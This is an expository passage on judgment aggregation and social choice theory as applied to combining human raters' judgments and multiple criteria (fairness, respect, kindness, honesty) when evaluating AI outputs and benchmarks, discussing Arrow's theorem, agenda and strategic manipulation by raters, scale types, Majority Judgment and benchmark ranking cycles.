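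The majority answers to P and Q match rater 1's, those to P and S match rater 2's, and those to Q and S match rater 3's. Whenever one of three raters accepts a plan and the other two reject it with different answers on P and Q, exactly one of these pairs leads to approval. Whoever writes the questions can therefore decide whether the plan is approved by choosing which pair to ask.

*Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) illustrates how the outcome can flip depending on which propositions are put to a vote. Its example is based on the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. An imagined committee of three decides whether to move the parliament and whether to move the government. One member would move both, one only the parliament and one only the government. If the committee votes on each move separately, both pass. But the real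 parliament also considered a motion that the two should not be in different cities. If the committee votes on moving the parliament and on keeping the two together, the first motion passes and the second fails, so the parliament moves and the government stays in Bonn.

Questions like S can be as natural as P and Q. Hardly anyone would think of asking S about the clinic plan, but whether to keep parliament and government together is a natural thing to vote on, and similar questions arise for AI systems. Suppose raters are deciding whether a chatbot should write satirical poems about the head of government and about the leader of the opposition. Asking whether it should treat the two requests alike is at least as natural as asking about each separately. If one rater would allow both poems, one only the first and one only the second, the choice of questions determines whether the chatbot writes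 both poems or only one, and which one.

Cariani and colleagues see no reason to think that every decision has one privileged set of basic questions. If the result depends on the questions, a group has to agree on them before it votes, and it may have no good way to do so. Anyone who can influence the wording can also influence the result. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, treats this as a general problem, since whoever sets the agenda can manipulate a result that depends on which propositions the group considers. In *Judgement aggregation*, Dietrich proves that a general form of the premise-based procedure is possible when the premises are logically independent. Requiring independence doesn't solve the problem, though, because the pairs P and Q, P and S, and Q and S all meet that requirement.

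Cariani and colleagues find that some other rules give the same result however the group frames its questions, but that these rules generally can't treat all voters equally if the group has to answer every question. In the clinic table, changing the questions can put any of the three answer sheets in the position of any other, so a rule that ignores framing and treats the raters equally has no basis for preferring one sheet. Nor can it choose the only other position, that the plan is neither fair nor respectful of wishes, because all three raters reject that and rules that ignore framing have to respect unanimity. A group can avoid this problem by leaving some questions open, for example by voting only on R, which is the same proposition in every version.

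### When raters reject the connection rule

So far the raters have all accepted the same connection rule. Universities write down their requirements for tenure, but there is no written rule for combining fairness with patients' wishes.

Suppose all three raters agree that the plan is fair and that it overrides some patients' wishes. The designer of the evaluation has decided that an acceptable plan must be fair and respect patients' wishes, so the premise-based procedure rejects this one. But raters 1 and 2 think that fairness is enough when appointments are scarce, and they would accept the plan. The designer's rule overrules them, although they reject it and the designer never asked them about it. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each rater would apply their own rule and the plan would pass 2 to 1.

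Raters can also disagree about which premises matter. If two raters find a plan fair and respectful of people's wishes but reject it because it lengthens waiting times, the designer can add a question about waiting times. That wouldn't help in the previous case, where the raters already had every question they needed. Adding the question can also create a new dispute, because a rater who thinks waiting times are irrelevant may truthfully answer that the plan lengthens them, and the rule would then count her answer against a plan she accepts.

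In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) similarly divide a moral judgment into three sub-questions: which features of a situation matter, how they combine into an evaluation, and what that evaluation implies about whether an action is permissible. Their example is a system deciding whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. Three features matter: the picture shows a naked child, it is in the public domain, and it is a historical document. Removing the post does well on nudity, badly on historical status, and is neutral on public-domain status. Leaving it up does badly on nudity and well on the other two.

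The result can depend on the rule the system uses, even when the relevant features and how each option does on them stay the same. If the system counts the features in favour, leaving the post up wins by two to one. If it judges each option by a single decisive feature, both can do badly. A rule that requires at least two features in favour permits only leaving the post up, while a rule that lets any feature veto an option permits neither.

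Letting the raters vote on the connection rule would stop the designer from imposing it. But the impossibility theorem for groups that vote on their own rule would then apply, and the premise-based procedure could still go against most of the raters. List gives a four-person table that fits the clinic case if we add a fourth rater who thinks the plan is fair and respects wishes but denies that this makes it acceptable. P, Q and the connection rule then each pass 3 to 1, so the group approves a plan that three of the four raters reject. The fourth rater is one of those three, even though her votes for P and Q helped the plan pass.

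### Raters who misreport a premise

Under the premise-based procedure, rater 2 can block the clinic plan by pretending to think it is unfair, and rater 3 can block it by misreporting her view on patients' wishes. Rater 1 has no reason to lie, since honest reporting already gives the result she wants. So misreporting benefits raters who reject the conclusion but whose honest answer on one of the premises helps it pass.

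Whether raters manipulate the vote depends on what they care about. Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate a vote, which depends only on the procedure, from the incentive, which also depends on the voters' motives. *Outcome-oriented* raters care first about the group's verdict on R. *Reason-oriented* raters care first about the group's answers on the premises. If rater 2 is reason-oriented, he wants the group to conclude that the plan is fair and that it disregards wishes. He can't do better than vote that way, because his vote on each premise affects only the group's answer on that premise.

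Outcome-oriented raters do best by voting "yes" on every premise if they accept R, and "no" on every premise if they reject it. If all three clinic raters do this, P and Q each fail 2 to 1, so the plan fails. Dietrich and List prove that when everyone is outcome-oriented and votes this way, the premise-based procedure always gives the same verdict on R as the conclusion-based one.

The conclusion-based procedure records the true number of raters who accept the plan. With strategic raters, the premise-based procedure falsely records that most of them think the plan unfair and that most think it disregards patients' wishes. The argument from public reasons is then much weaker, because patients would be contesting reasons that the raters made up to get the verdict they wanted. De Clippel and Eliaz's strategic raters all want the correct decision, whereas outcome-oriented raters each try to make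 the group agree with them.

The conclusion-based procedure prevents this kind of manipulation because each rater casts one vote on one question, and voting against your own view can only move the majority away from it. List and Dietrich also prove that no procedure can prevent manipulation while accepting every pattern of opinion, treating raters equally, respecting unanimity and giving complete and consistent answers on the premises, the rule and the conclusion. The conclusion-based procedure avoids this conflict because it gives no answers on the premises.

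Conclusion-based aggregation, which asks raters only for an overall verdict, discourages exaggeration if the group counts votes but not if it averages scores. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three raters score a chatbot's response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two give it a 6, so the average is 5 if she answers honestly. If she says 0, the average drops to 4, closer to what she wants. The median is 6 in both cases, so lying gains her nothing if the group uses the median.

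List suggests that open discussion might keep people honest because a liar risks exposure, and because people who talk to each other may start to think about the group's interest instead of their own. He leaves open how far either effect can be relied on. Raters who work alone and never meet would get neither benefit. An organisation could also avoid telling raters how their answers will affect the verdict, since rater 3 can't deliberately block a plan if she doesn't know which answer would block it. But this is hard to reconcile with Pettit's view that the premise-based procedure is valuable for its openness about reasons.

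### Whether a vote can replace moral reasoning

When people can't agree on how fairness and patients' wishes combine, a vote could settle the matter without resolving the moral question. Conitzer and colleagues think that *social choice theory*, the study of how groups combine their members' views, should guide developers who train AI systems on feedback from people who disagree. Standard training on human feedback assumes that everyone's preferences reflect one true reward function, plus noise. When people disagree about values, the training still combines their views, but in a way that nobody chose and few can see. Conitzer and colleagues propose that a jury rank the responses and that an explicit rule combine the rankings before the reward model learns from them. They expect this to be fairer, to give more accurate feedback on factual questions and to be more widely accepted.

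Baum and Slavkovik say they disagree with this paper. They distinguish *social aggregation*, which combines different people's judgments, from *moral aggregation*, which combines the considerations for and against an option. They argue that social aggregation can't replace moral aggregation and only moves it elsewhere, often where it is harder to see. Even a simple vote requires moral choices about who takes part, how to record their views and which counting rule to use.

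In the clinic case, someone has to weigh fairness against patients' wishes whichever procedure is used. Under the premise-based procedure, the designer does this moral aggregation by writing the connection rule, and under the conclusion-based procedure, each rater does it privately before voting. The choice between the procedures decides whether the plan goes ahead.

Conitzer and colleagues wrote a year earlier, so they don't reply to this directly, but their paper suggests an answer. They never claim that a combining rule is morally neutral. They leave open who should give feedback, in what form and with what weight, and they ask whether democratic norms such as counting everyone equally should apply to AI at all. Using an explicit moral theory doesn't avoid the problem either, because someone has to choose the theory. If the moral choices have to be made somewhere, it is better to make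 them in an explicit rule that outsiders can inspect than inside a reward model.

They also describe a way to avoid imposing a designer's connection rule. People would rank a system's responses and justify their rankings by saying how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed menu. The system would learn to rate responses on each principle separately and to combine those ratings into an overall one, so the combination would come from the raters' own verdicts. Baum and Slavkovik could object that somebody still writes the menu, and that a learned combination is the kind of hidden moral aggregation that worries them. If raters combine the principles in different ways, the learned rule also may not match any rater's.

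Baum and Slavkovik are right that voting doesn't remove the need for moral reasoning, but they don't think developers should stop combining people's judgments. Conitzer and colleagues, for their part, don't think that combining judgments settles every moral question. The two papers also partly agree about when a collective verdict is the wrong goal. Baum and Slavkovik think a phone owner who objects to nudity should be able to have the phone block nude images, whatever other people think. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups who disagree strongly could have separate AI systems. The health service can't use separate systems if all its patients compete for the same appointments.

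When a group does have to share a decision, Baum and Slavkovik want the moral assumptions to be explicit and open to challenge and revision. Voting on P and Q makes the raters' reasons visible but leaves the connection rule to the designer, who may never state or defend it. Voting on R lets raters use their own rules but doesn't reveal what they are. The health service could let the vote on R decide and also ask raters how they answered P and Q and how they combined those answers. This would tell patients more than either vote alone and show the health service when the two procedures disagree.

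## Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

A rater who judges the clinic plan as a whole must herself combine two criteria, fairness and respect for patients' wishes. If each is pass-or-fail, she only has to check whether the plan passes both. Her task is harder when she must choose the best of several outputs and none is best on every criterion.

Suppose a patient asks the health service's chatbot for an earlier appointment, and the chatbot drafts three replies. Reply X gently explains that the same queue applies to everyone. Reply Y curtly lists clinics with shorter waits and lets her choose. Reply Z warmly promises to move her ahead of other patients, at a clinic the chatbot has picked. One rater ranks the replies on fairness, respect for the patient's wishes, and kindness.

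| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | X | Y | Z |
| Respect | Y | Z | X |
| Kindness | Z | X | Y |

An obvious rule is to compare the replies two at a time and prefer the one that is better on more criteria. X beats Y on fairness and kindness, Y beats Z on fairness and respect, and Z beats X on respect and kindness. This is Condorcet's cycle, and it comes from one person whose ranking on each criterion is coherent. Whichever reply the rater picks, another is better on two of the three criteria, so there is no best reply. If she labels all three pairs this way, each reply wins once and loses once, so a reward model fitted to her labels gives all three replies the same score.

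Giving the three criteria different weights doesn't remove the cycle if each has less than half the total weight, because any two still outweigh the third. If one has more than half, it settles every comparison by itself, and the others matter only when the options tie on it.

Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, adds that there is a principled way to determine who votes in an election, but not which criteria belong on a list. If the rubric's designer splits fairness into three sub-criteria that all rank the replies alike, fairness gets three of the five votes, and X wins.

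### Arrow's conditions for criteria

Arrow's theorem shows that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority rule. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied it to scientists who choose between theories by criteria such as accuracy and simplicity. He treats each criterion as a voter whose ballot is the ranking on that criterion. A combining rule takes these rankings and returns one overall ranking, which may contain ties but can't be circular. The theorem says that with three or more options, no rule meets all four of these conditions:

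- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives an overall ranking for every possible pattern of rankings on the criteria.
- *Weak Pareto*: an output that is better than another on every criterion is better overall.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no criterion such that being better on it always makes an output better overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall ranking of two outputs depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, and not on any third output.

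Arrow's theorem is a special case of Dietrich and List's, but the cycle gives a direct proof for three criteria and a rule that never declares a tie. The rule has to rank X, Y and Z, and every ranking goes against at least one of the three majorities. Suppose it ranks X above Z, although X is better only on fairness. By independence, it must rank X above Z whenever X is better than Z on fairness and worse on the other two criteria.

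In a different pattern, the fairness ranking is X, Z, Y, while Z is above both X and Y on respect and kindness. The rule still puts X above Z. It also puts Z above Y, because Z is better on every criterion, so it must put X above Y. This holds whatever the order of X and Y on respect and kindness, so fairness alone determines how the rule ranks X and Y. Repeating the step with the outputs in other positions extends this to every pair, which makes fairness a dictator.

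Weak Pareto is the hardest condition to reject. One could object that more of a quality isn't always better, since a reply can be too warm. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suggest redefining the criterion in such cases, for example as closeness to the right amount of warmth.

Rejecting non-dictatorship is more tempting. A developer might want kindness to count only between equally honest replies. Okasha discusses a similar rule in science, where a strict empiricist might rank theories by fit with the data and use simplicity to break ties. Such a rule meets the other three conditions. But someone must rank all the criteria by priority, and scores on the top criterion may contain errors. Okasha points out that data are noisy, so a theory that fits them slightly better may only be fitting the noise. Honesty scores have errors too, and on a fine-grained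 scale two replies would almost never tie, so a chance difference of one point would outweigh any difference in kindness. The developer could instead make honesty a pass-or-fail test, but would then need a rule for combining the remaining criteria to rank the replies that pass.

Many leaderboards average each model's ranks across several measures. This breaks independence, because adding one model can reverse the order of two others. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The results come from HELM, an evaluation framework that also records how long each model takes and how long its answers are. On high school world history, Claude-3-Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models, but adding a sixteenth, Llama-2, reversed their order. Llama-2 was the least accurate, but it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and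 slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two it lowered only Claude-3-Opus's speed rank. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Average ranks can also be manipulated. In the cycle, X, Y and Z each have ranks of 1, 2 and 3, so they tie. Suppose the chatbot adds a fourth reply, a clumsier version of X that ranks just below X on every criterion. The ranks of X still add up to 6, but those of Y now add up to 8 and those of Z to 7, so adding the worse reply makes X win.

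A rater who needs only the best output, not a full ranking, is hardly better off, because according to Okasha, similar impossibility results arise once the choice has to meet some reasonable requirements. With only two outputs, the theorem doesn't apply and majority rule works.

### Whether every pattern of rankings can occur

Unrestricted domain is the condition that philosophers have disputed most. Okasha first found it reasonable unless two criteria are linked, for example if a more accurate theory were always less simple. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, objects that some criteria can rank given options in only one way, a property later called *rigidity*. Simplicity is such a criterion because which of two theories is simpler depends only on the theories themselves, whereas which fits the data better also depends on what the data turn out to be.

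Morreau built a small model of science with seven theories and two criteria, fit and simplicity. Seven items can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, so an unrestricted domain would contain more than 2.2 billion pairs of rankings. In his model at most 511 pairs can occur, one for each possible body of data. He concludes that Arrow's theorem does not apply to this case, because it assumes an unrestricted domain.

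The kindness of a reply seems rigid in the same way. A reply's words are fixed, so if Z is kinder than X to this patient, it's hard to see how the same two replies could have compared differently.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts that he had overlooked this, but denies that it removes the threat. The theorem does not require anything close to an unrestricted domain, and impossibility results hold for many smaller ones. He reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark for two criteria without ties, one of them rigid. Some rules meet Arrow's other conditions in this case, but among any three options, a single criterion decides the order of at least one pair. Hedden and Nebel cite a related result by Nguyen for domains that are unrestricted except for one rigid criterion. For any three options, either the rigid criterion determines the overall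 order of some pair, or another criterion determines the overall order of all three.

A theorem in Morreau's own paper matters more for AI oversight. It replaces unrestricted domain with *richness*, which requires only that every pattern of rankings on three options occurs for some three options. It also replaces independence with *neutrality*, which here means that the rule ranks two pairs of options the same way whenever every criterion does. No rule on a rich domain satisfies neutrality, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship together.

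Morreau leaves open whether real science is rich in this sense, but an evaluation of a chatbot probably is. The raters, or a model trained on their judgments, may apply one rule to many thousands of replies. Even if each reply's kindness is fixed, some set of three replies will form the cycle, and other sets of three will form every other pattern.

Neutrality is the remaining condition to question. Morreau sees nothing unscientific in giving simplicity more weight in physics than in ecology, and kindness may likewise count for more in a reply to a bereaved patient than in one about parking. Hedden and Nebel suspect that when weights seem to vary like this, people haven't yet found the most basic criteria. Either way, varying the weights between requests doesn't help much, because a chatbot could draft enough replies to a single request to produce every pattern.

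### Scores that allow comparison across criteria

Rankings leave out how much better one output is than another. The economist Amartya Sen proposed giving the rule more information, and Okasha considers this the most promising way out for criteria. How much information a set of scores contains depends on the scale:

- On an *ordinal* scale only the order means anything, so any relabelling that keeps the order is equally good.
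- On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences can be compared, but the unit and the zero point are arbitrary.
- On a *ratio* scale, such as length, zero means none and only the unit is arbitrary.

According to Okasha, replacing rankings with interval scores doesn't avoid the impossibility if each criterion keeps its own arbitrary unit and zero. The rule also needs some way to compare scores across criteria. If one point means the same amount of value on every criterion, the rater can add the points, and the sum meets all four of Arrow's conditions, adapted for scores. The following scores fit the three rankings in the cycle.

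| Reply | Fairness | Respect | Kindness | Sum | Sum with respect doubled | Sum with kindness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 | 5 | 17 | 20 | 22 |
| Y | 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 24 | 18 |
| Z | 2 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 19 | 24 |

The sums put the replies in a definite order, which removes the cycle. But each reply wins under one of the three weightings, and Arrow's conditions don't favour any weighting over the others. Okasha connects this to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice" because scientists who share the same criteria may reasonably weight them differently. Arrow's theorem shows that no acceptable rule exists for rankings alone, but many exist for comparable scores, which is the situation Kuhn described.

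Stegenga accepts that the theorem applies to science but thinks Sen's solution is rarely available. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but nobody could do that for the rival 1940s theories that genes are made of protein or of DNA. Even when two criteria both have numerical scores, he sees no reason to think a unit of one corresponds to a unit of the other. Okasha's main example of Sen's solution is Bayesian reasoning, which ranks theories by multiplying their prior probability by the probability of the evidence given the theory. Stegenga replies that turning simplicity and the other criteria into probabilities would need a combining rule, and the theorem would apply to that rule too.

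Okasha answers that criteria don't have to share a scale. If each has its own ratio scale without negative values, percentage changes are comparable, and that is enough to avoid the impossibility. Suppose reply A scores 8 for honesty and 4 for kindness, and reply B scores 6 and 7. The sums are 12 and 13, so B wins. If the rater marks kindness out of 5 instead of 10, the kindness scores become 2 and 3.5, the sums become 10 and 9.5, and A wins. Multiplying the scores instead makes B win on both scales, by 42 to 32 on the first and 21 to 16 on the second.

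Multiplying scores requires a meaningful zero, though. If the kindness scale ran from 10 to 20, the products would be 8 × 14 = 112 and 6 × 17 = 102, and A would win. It isn't obvious what zero kindness would mean. Okasha grants that in many cases neither kind of comparison is available, and sees little real disagreement with Stegenga.

### Adding an honesty score to a kindness score

Honesty and kindness may not even have the same kind of scale. Suppose a rater can say how much more honest one reply is than another, but can say only which of two replies is kinder. Honesty then has an interval scale and kindness an ordinal one. Hedden and Nebel study mixtures like this using a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya. She keeps unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto, and requires the rule to treat outputs with identical scores as equal. She adds two more conditions:

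- *Continuity*: a clear preference for one output survives sufficiently small changes in the scores.
- *Invariance*: the overall ranking stays the same when each scale is replaced by an equally good one.

If the criteria fall into groups that aren't comparable with each other, one group must decide everything, and the others can't even break ties. With honesty and kindness as the only criteria, the rule would have to ignore one of them.

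As a makeshift solution, the rater could treat honesty as ordinal too, but this discards information and brings back Arrow's original theorem. She could instead invent numbers for kindness, for instance by counting how many other replies are less kind, but then the result depends on irrelevant replies. If she drops continuity, she can use a rule that puts honesty first and uses kindness to break ties, but Hedden and Nebel find such absolute priorities too extreme for many concepts. They also don't want to rely on direct comparisons between criteria, since they think it makes no sense to compare how courageous a person is with how honest she is.

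Hedden and Nebel's own solution is to reject invariance. The theorem's framework records only numbers, and a set of numbers can double for two reasons. Someone may have measured the same objects in half-inches instead of inches, or the objects may be twice as long. Invariance requires the ranking to stay the same in both cases, although only a change of unit clearly has to leave it unchanged. Hedden and Nebel therefore apply the aggregation rule to the degrees of each quality, such as a length of five inches, instead of to bare numbers.

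On this view it can make sense to add an honesty score to a kindness score. If the rater starts marking kindness out of 5 instead of 10, she has to double its weight, which keeps the ranking of A and B the same. If both replies really became half as kind, she might reasonably change her mind about which is better. But the points for kindness then reflect a judgment about how much honesty a step in kindness is worth, which can't be made by measuring kindness alone. Hedden and Nebel say they don't defend any particular method for making such comparisons, so the rater or the rubric's designer still has to make that judgment.

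Adding the scores also assumes that a given increase in kindness improves a reply by the same amount at every level of honesty. A rater might think that kindness makes an honest reply better but a deceptive one worse, because the patient is more likely to believe it. No weighted sum of the two scores can represent that view.

### Grades in place of rankings

Grades are a compromise between rankings and numerical scores. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes that an evaluator grade each option on each criterion, using the same scale for every criterion, such as excellent, good, middling and poor. The grades have an order, but the distances between them have no meaning. Infinitely many rules meet all his conditions, which include versions of most of Arrow's, such as that the ranking has no cycles and that adding a third option never reverses the order of two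 others.

One such rule turns each grade into points and adds them up. Boyer-Kassem dislikes it because nothing justifies the choice of points, and because a mistake in one grade always affects the total. He prefers *Majority Judgment*, a method that its inventors, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, designed for ranking wines and political candidates. The overall grade is the median, and if two options have the same median, the grades on either side of it break the tie. Applied to the three replies, with grades that match the cycle, the method works like this:

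| Reply | Fairness | Respect | Kindness | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Excellent | Poor | Good | Good |
| Y | Middling | Excellent | Poor | Middling |
| Z | Poor | Middling | Excellent | Middling |

X wins. Y and Z tie because each has one excellent, one middling and one poor grade, and the method ignores which criterion each grade came from.

Boyer-Kassem argues for Majority Judgment on the grounds that it resists grading errors. Ideally, if X ranks above Y overall, a mistaken grade on a criterion where Y is already better could neither raise Y's overall grade nor lower X's. No rule that meets his other conditions achieves this for every pair of options, but Majority Judgment is the only one that achieves it for *polarised* pairs, in which criteria with higher grades for one option have lower grades for the other.

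This resistance is a drawback in oversight. The median of three grades doesn't depend on how bad the worst one is, so X wins despite a poor grade for respect, and a reply with a poor grade for honesty could win in the same way. The poor grade may well be correct, and for some criteria a single poor grade should be enough to reject an output.

Grades also have to be comparable across criteria. "Good" for kindness has to be higher than "middling" for fairness, and Hedden and Nebel doubt that such comparisons make sense. If the rater graded kindness one step more strictly, X would drop to an overall "middling" and tie with Y. With several raters, the result can also depend on whether the organisation combines raters or criteria first.

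### Cycles in AI benchmarks

Gordienko and colleagues asked how often actual rankings of AI models form cycles. On the formal logic questions in MMLU, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers, Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster, and GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. When they searched through different sets of three measures, they found such a cycle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

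Like Morreau, they think unrestricted domain is the condition to give up, but they test in the data whether the rankings have enough structure. They propose three restrictions. Under each one, majority rule over the measures is guaranteed to give a ranking without cycles and meet Arrow's other conditions, though the first two also require an odd number of measures.

- *Single-peakedness*: the models can be arranged in a line, for instance from small to large, so that on each measure one point on the line is best and models get worse as you move away from it. With three models, this means that one of them is never last.
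- *Group separability*: every set of three or more models splits into two parts, and on each measure one part is entirely above the other. With three models, one of them is never in the middle.
- *Distance restriction*: the rankings on any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

The chatbot's replies fail all three tests. Each reply ranks last on one criterion and in the middle on another, and any two of the rankings put two pairs of replies in opposite orders.

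They tested 83 sets of three to five models with 42 sets of three to six measures, drawn from four versions of accuracy plus speed and answer length. At least one restriction held in all 57 subjects for 46.5 percent of the combinations. Majority rule often worked without the restrictions too, giving a ranking without cycles in 93.7 percent of individual cases, compared with 66.6 percent for random rankings. With three measures, the result depended heavily on which three were used.

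| Measures | Single-peaked | Group-separable | No cycle under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

Cycles are rare when the measures are nearly duplicates and more common when they concern different things. None of the measures is about values, and the models are old, so these percentages don't carry over to fairness, respect and kindness. Criteria that people list separately because they expect them to conflict probably resemble the measures in the last row more than those in the first.

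Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking for the restrictions first and, if none holds, checking directly whether majority rule gives a complete ranking. If it doesn't, one model may still beat every other. If no model does, they suggest a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, an online collection of machine-learning data, only four met one of the restrictions, but 40 gave a complete ranking. Another 21 had a model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist that left out at least one model.

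They let the choice from the shortlist depend on the application's priorities, such as picking the most accurate model when accuracy is the main aim. The shortlist of chatbot replies is X, Y and Z, so the rater still has to decide how much weight to give fairness, respect and kindness.

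## Many raters and many criteria: the order of combining and the choice of weights

An evaluation with several raters and several criteria has to combine scores across both, and it can start with either. With scores in place of votes, the premise-based procedure combines raters first. For example, it averages everyone's honesty scores, averages everyone's kindness scores, and then merges the two averages into an overall score. The conclusion-based procedure combines criteria first, merging each rater's scores into one overall score and then averaging those across raters.

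### When the order changes the result

The order makes no difference if the organisation uses averages throughout and one shared set of weights. Suppose honesty counts for 0.6 and kindness for 0.4. Rater 1 gives a chatbot's reply 9 for honesty and 4 for kindness, and rater 2 gives it 5 and 8. Their weighted scores are 7.0 and 6.2, which average 6.6. Averaging each criterion first gives 7 and 6, and 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 is also 6.6, because both methods add up the same products in a different order. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write for online shops, averages three AI judges' scores on each ability and then applies weights. Applying the weights first would give the same totals.

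The order of combining can change the result when raters have their own weights. Suppose rater 1 weights honesty 0.9 and kindness 0.1, and scores a reply 9 for honesty and 1 for kindness. Rater 2 has the reverse weights and the reverse scores. Each rater's overall score is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, so the average is 8.2. But if the organisation averages the scores and the weights first, each criterion has a score of 5 and a weight of 0.5, and the overall score is 5.

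The gap arises because each rater gives the high score to the criterion they weight most. In general, the average of the overall scores equals the score computed from averages plus, for each criterion, the covariance between weights and scores (the average of their products minus the product of their averages). Here the covariance is 4.1 − 2.5 = 1.6 for each of the two criteria, which accounts for the 3.2-point gap. If the raters kept their weights but swapped scores, each would give the reply 1.8 overall, and the score computed from averages would still be 5. So a 5 could come from a reply that both raters like very much or from one that both dislike.

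Which figure to trust depends on why the scores differ. Honesty is partly a factual matter, so rater 2 may have given the reply a 1 for honesty because it contains a false statement that rater 1 missed. In that case, the 8.2 hardly reflects the problem, because rater 2 gives honesty little weight. Averaging each criterion first at least brings honesty down to 5. If the raters understand the reply equally well but have different standards, 8.2 correctly reflects that both are happy with it, while 5 matches neither rater's reaction.

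The order can matter even with shared weights if the organisation uses medians. In this example, honesty and kindness count equally.

| | Honesty | Kindness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rater 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Mean | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Median | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The order of combining doesn't affect the result with means, but it can with medians. Here the median score on each of the two criteria is 8, which would make the reply an 8, while the median of the raters' overall scores is 5. This is the same problem as in the clinic table, but with scores. The median protects a panel against a rater who exaggerates, so an organisation that wants that protection has to accept that the order of combining will matter.

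Pass marks have the same effect. If a reply must score at least 5 on both criteria, the reply in the table passes with averages of 6 and 6, although only rater 1 would pass it. A reply can also fail when most raters would pass it. If two raters give a reply 6 on both criteria and the third gives it 1 on both, the averages are about 4.3 and the reply fails. With yes-or-no votes and an "and" rule, the premise-based procedure can never block an output that most raters accept, but with averaged scores it can.

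Claussen and Røisland (2014), in *The Discursive Dilemma in Monetary Policy*, studied this problem for a central bank's board, which can vote on the interest rate directly or on the premises behind it. They find that under majority voting the two methods can give different results in two situations. One is when members disagree about at least two premises, as raters 2 and 3 do in the table. The other is when the relationship between a premise and the decision changes direction, in which case disagreement about that one premise is enough. Suppose three raters agree that the ideal warmth for a reply is 5 out of 10 and that quality drops two points for each step away from that. They rate the reply's warmth at 2, 5 and 8. The median warmth is 5, which gives the reply a quality score of 10. But the raters' own quality scores are 4, 10 and 4, with a median of 4, because one finds the reply too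 cold and another finds it too warm.

An earlier paper, *A quantitative discursive dilemma* by Claussen and Røisland (2007), treats the general case, in which a group estimates several quantities and the result of a formula applied to them. Under conditions like independence and neutrality, the formula's form determines whether the group's estimates can be consistent with it. For example, an organisation might multiply criterion scores to get an overall score, which avoids some problems of scale. If one rater gives 8 and 2 and another gives 2 and 8, each rater's product is 16, but the average scores are 5 and 5, with a product of 25. The organisation can fix this by combining the raters' scores with the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. The group's score on each criterion is then 4, and 4 × 4 = 16.

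### Why agreement within each criterion isn't enough

Raters who can only rank outputs on each criterion provide less information than raters who can score them. In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem* (2002), List considers how to combine each group member's rankings on several criteria into one overall ranking. Each ranking counts as a separate voter, so three raters and three criteria amount to nine voters. If every combination of rankings can occur, Arrow's theorem applies directly, and any rule that meets his other conditions must always follow one rater's ranking on one criterion. List calls this a double dictatorship.

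The political theorist David Miller proposed a remedy for cycles in group decisions. People choosing an industrial policy may have chaotic overall rankings because each ranking mixes several issues, such as economic growth, employment and ecological sustainability. If they rank the policies on each issue separately, the rankings for each issue may be single-peaked, an orderly pattern in which each person has one favourite point on a shared line.

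List accepts that this may be true but proves that it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the rankings within each criterion are single-peaked, and that the rule satisfies weak Pareto and independence, now applied to all raters and criteria together. Then some criterion is *dominant*, meaning that whenever all raters rank X above Y on that criterion, the group ranks X above Y, however the raters rank them on the other criteria.

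The chatbot's three replies show why. If three raters, instead of one, all rank X first on fairness, Y first on respect and Z first on kindness, with the rest of each ranking as before, the cycle remains even though they agree on every criterion.

List's proof begins with cases where the raters agree with one another on each criterion. Unanimous rankings are always single-peaked, so every combination of rankings across the criteria can still occur. The criteria then take the place of the voters in Arrow's theorem, and one of them, say honesty, must be a dictator.

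The second step extends this to raters who disagree by using a third reply, Z, as in the proof for a single rater. Suppose every rater ranks X above Y on honesty, but they disagree about X and Y on the other criteria. Let every rater place Z between X and Y on honesty and above both on every other criterion. The group must then rank X above Z and Z above Y, and therefore X above Y. The rankings stay single-peaked, since Z can lie between X and Y on the line.

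The theorem doesn't determine whose judgment prevails when raters disagree on the dominant criterion. List describes a class of rules for this case, called *lexicographic hierarchies of dimensions*. The organisation puts the criteria in order of importance and takes a majority vote on the first. It uses the second criterion only when the vote on the first is a tie, the third only when the second is also tied, and so on. Such a rule meets all of List's other conditions and gives no single rater control. But an odd number of raters who never rank two outputs as equal can't produce a tie, so the criteria below the first would have no effect.

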